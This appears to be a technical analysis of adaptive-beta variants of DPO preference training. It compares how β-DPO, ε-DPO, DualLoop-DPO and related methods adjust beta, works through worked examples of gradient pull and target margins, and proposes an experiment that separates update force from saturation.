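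β-DPO and SP²DPO move beta the same way for opposite reasons. Wu and colleagues raise it on obvious pairs to hold the model back, while He and colleagues raise it on large, confident gaps to push the model harder. At any given moment, a higher beta can't do both to the same pair.

### ε-DPO's measurement on Anthropic HH

Lee and colleagues checked whether their ε-DPO rule agrees with β-DPO's. They trained models on Anthropic HH with ordinary DPO at several betas, then applied ε-DPO's test to the preference pairs. Pairs for which the test would raise beta had smaller implicit reward margins on average than pairs for which it would lower beta. ε-DPO therefore tends to adjust beta in the opposite direction from β-DPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that β-DPO's pair-level version failed because it gave confusing pairs too little gradient weight.

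The measurement shows that the rules conflict, but not which is better. ε-DPO changes a pair's beta by only about 1%, so the extra gradient weight could hardly produce a large gain on its own. Pair-level β-DPO may have failed because its formula can make beta negative.

### DualLoop-DPO

DualLoop-DPO, which Chai introduced in 2026, uses a higher beta both as an accelerator and as a brake. The accelerator is a fast loop that responds to each batch:

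$$\beta_{\text{total}} = \beta_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \lambda \tilde H)$$

Here $\tilde H$ is the batch's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ is 4. With a base of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.5, the batch gets a beta of 0.3. The brake is a slow loop that changes the base:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\,\exp\left(\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ema}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

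$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ema}}$ is a running average of the KL divergence from the reference model, the target is 0.04, and $\eta$ is 0.01. The loop does not change the base while the average is within 10% of the target.

The two loops rely on opposite effects of raising beta. A higher beta strengthens a pair's pull while its implicit reward margin is below 1.28 and weakens it above that, so the accelerator works on pairs the model has barely learned and the brake on pairs it has learned well. At the start of training, the slow loop probably has the opposite of its intended effect. The divergence is zero, so the loop cuts the base by 1% per step to let the model move further. But every margin is also zero, so a lower beta weakens every pair's pull. If the divergence stayed near zero, the base would fall from 0.1 to its floor of 0.05 in about 70 steps.

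Chai doesn't specify whether $\tilde H$ measures uncertainty about the preference or about the next token. If it is the normalised entropy of the predicted preference, it equals its maximum of 1 at the start of training, when all margins are zero. Beta would then start at five times its base value and fall as the model learned, so the fast loop would act partly as a schedule for the whole run.

Chai's test used only about 300 training pairs, 120 steps and one random seed. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared answers to 200 held-out prompts. The table gives DualLoop-DPO's win rates in per cent:

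| Compared with | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static beta | – | – | 86.3 |
| Annealed beta | – | – | 86.0 |
| β-DPO | 91.3 | 63.8 | 77.6 |
| ε-DPO | 91.0 | 63.9 | 77.5 |

An annealed beta changes on a fixed schedule. The size of the win over β-DPO depends heavily on the judge, and Chai attributes the disagreement between judges to style in near-ties.

The 86% is also hard to reconcile with another of Chai's results. In a preliminary test on 50 prompts, a model trained with a static beta of 0.2 beat the starting model in 92% of comparisons according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini. DualLoop-DPO beat the starting model in 87%. If the judges had rated all the models on a single scale of quality, the two trained models would be nearly tied. The judges may instead have responded to some trait that has little effect on comparisons with the starting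 model but decides comparisons between trained models.

The ablations offer limited support for raising beta on uncertain batches. Removing the fast loop lowered the win rate from 86% to 80%, and removing the smoothing of the KL average lowered it to 78%. Most of the advantage didn't depend on the fast loop. With only one seed, it's also unclear whether the 6-point drop from removing the loop would recur.

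DualLoop-DPO also beat static beta on safety prompts from Anthropic HH, in 83.3% of comparisons. But it won only 30.5% against the untrained model, so its advantage here was mainly that it degraded the model less than static beta did.

Chai's rule assumes that the labels on uncertain examples contain something to learn and aren't just random. Chai had 90 prompts judged three times and found that about 7% of verdicts flipped, regardless of entropy. This is some evidence that the labels aren't purely random, but a judge with a consistent bias would also give stable verdicts.

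### An uncertain, an easy and a mislabelled pair

The threshold of 1.28 and the target margin, which always shrinks as beta rises, both follow from the DPO loss and explain much of the disagreement.

The table shows both applied to three pairs partway through training. The assumed share of raters who would agree with the label is 60% for the uncertain pair, 99% for the easy pair and 10% for the mislabelled one.

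| Pair | Current $h$ | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.2 | Target $h$ at β = 0.1 | Target $h$ at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 2 | 0.045 | 0.080 | 4 | 2 |
| Easy | 30 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 | 46 | 23 |
| Mislabelled | −10 | 0.073 | 0.176 | −22 | −11 |

On the uncertain pair, doubling beta strengthens the pull by 78% but halves the target. Lee and colleagues and Chai describe the change in pull. Wu and colleagues' claim that a low beta permits bolder updates fits the change in target, since halving beta lets the model move twice as far, but each step towards the target is weaker.

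On the easy pair, doubling beta cuts the pull by 90% and halves the target. Both effects support Wu et al.'s view that a high beta is cautious on obvious pairs. Earlier in training, the same pair fits He et al.'s view that a high beta enforces the preference more strongly, because doubling beta at a margin of zero would double the pull. At SP²DPO's maximum beta of 0.3, raising beta further stops strengthening the pull once the log-ratio margin reaches about 4.3.

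The two methods also identify easy pairs at different times. SP²DPO sets beta before training, when every log-ratio margin is zero. β-DPO raises beta only once the model's own margins are large, when a higher beta usually slows further learning.

Any rule that raises beta when the model disagrees with a label strengthens the effect of the mislabelled pair. Doubling beta makes the gradient from that pair 2.4 times as large. β-DPO would lower beta in response to such pairs, which limits the immediate damage, although the method's stated purpose is to learn more from low-margin data.

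A low beta doesn't solve the problem, though, because a pair with only the wrong label has no finite target margin. Kruzhilov's model, with a tolerance of 0.001, predicts that training on the pair would stop at a margin of 46 for a beta of 0.1 and 26 for a beta of 0.2. The lower beta does less harm early on but more if training continues. Correcting the label, removing the pair or reducing its loss weight would address the error more directly.

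### Short and long training

The same trade-off appears in a simplified calculation for one pair whose label nothing contradicts. Suppose $h$ rises at a rate equal to the pull, and that no other pair affects it:

| Training time, arbitrary units | $h$ at β = 0.1 | $h$ at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 430 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 29.0 | 21.7 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 29.9 |

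In short training, the higher beta moves the model further because it makes each update larger. In long training, saturation outweighs this effect and the lower beta moves the model further. Kruzhilov observed a similar reversal in full training runs on HelpSteer3 with plain SGD. The run with a beta of 0.002 overtook the one with a beta of 0.01 in both gradient size and KL divergence, but only after the third pass through the data.

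This may help explain why the methods' inventors reached different conclusions. Wu and colleagues trained on Anthropic HH for roughly 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, long enough for a low static beta to ruin the model on high-gap data. Chai's 120 steps of four pairs probably left many margins near zero, where a higher beta mostly makes the gradient larger.

The effect of beta also depends on the optimiser. Under Adam, SP²DPO's high-beta pairs still start with more weight in the update than other pairs in the same batch. DualLoop-DPO gives the whole batch one beta, so its accelerator would work mainly when an uncertain batch follows more certain ones.

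Target margins are also a less reliable guide when beta depends on the current margin. If two raters label the same pair oppositely, ε-DPO tends to use a lower beta for the label the model agrees with and a higher one for the other, so the two updates no longer balance at the usual target. Also, in a single pass over the data, each pair contributes only one update, so the model can approach a pair's target only by learning from similar pairs.

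### Separating the force from the stopping point

The threshold and the target don't explain why papers report gains over a static beta from moving it in either direction. The direction may matter less than the average beta over the run, which several of these methods also change. The formulas also can't determine whether an uncertain pair has a subtle difference worth learning or a nearly random label.

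UNM-DPO provides the most direct evidence for lowering beta on uncertain prompts. It gives each prompt a noise scale between 0.5 and 2, and a larger scale means a lower effective beta. The scales have a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, so the method redistributes beta without changing its overall level much. To learn the scales, the method trains five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts. On the prompts a model wasn't trained on, a margin smaller than the raters' stated strength of preference favours a larger scale.

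With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-normalised version of UNM-DPO won 57.7% of 800 comparisons against the same method with a constant scale, with a reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for the constant scale. The difference is too large for the choice of prompts to explain, but each model had only one training seed. The learned scale may also reflect errors in the auxiliary models instead of disagreement among raters.

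In the same study, β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO at this model size, and its answers were more than twice as long. β-DPO also lowers beta on low-margin data, but a result this poor looks more like a failed run than evidence against lowering beta there. The study didn't exhaustively retune its baselines.

A method can also limit how far the model moves without adjusting beta. BDM-DPO, from *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), caps the reward margin, with a lower cap where the reference model is uncertain. Under ordinary DPO, lowering beta from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the share of confident hallucinations from 7.16% to 7.64% on 22,267 questions, while BDM-DPO's results stayed the same across those betas.

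Kruzhilov's normalised loss suggests a cleaner experiment. Give each pair two settings instead of one, a force $w_i$ and a sharpness $b_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{w_i}{b_i}\log\sigma(b_i h_i)$$

The pull is then $w_i\,\sigma(-b_i h_i)$. Changing $w_i$ scales it by the same factor at every margin, while changing $b_i$ affects how quickly it fades as the margin grows and the margin at which opposing labels balance. Ordinary DPO with a separate beta for each pair sets both $w_i$ and $b_i$ to $\beta_i$.

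Kruzhilov has come close to isolating the effect of sharpness for a shared beta. In the two UltraFeedback runs with matching losses, one run used twice the beta and half the learning rate of the other. Under plain SGD, this makes the initial updates equally strong, so the main difference is saturation. After six passes through the data, the two models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points, so the point at which the gradient fades can evidently matter a great deal in long training.

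The missing experiment would vary $w_i$ and $b_i$ separately across pairs. Before training, researchers could use several human ratings per pair to sort the pairs into uncertain, easy and deliberately mislabelled groups. One set of runs would change only $w_i$ between groups, another only $b_i$, and a third both. Each set would need a version with the direction of the change reversed and another with the same values shuffled among pairs. All runs would use the same average settings and a tuned learning rate.

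Testing the models at several points in training would then help distinguish between the explanations. If Lee and colleagues and Chai are right about force, raising $w_i$ on uncertain pairs should help early, even with $b_i$ fixed. If the benefit Wu and colleagues attribute to a low beta comes from a more distant target, lowering $b_i$ on those pairs should help with $w_i$ fixed, and the gain should grow as training continues.
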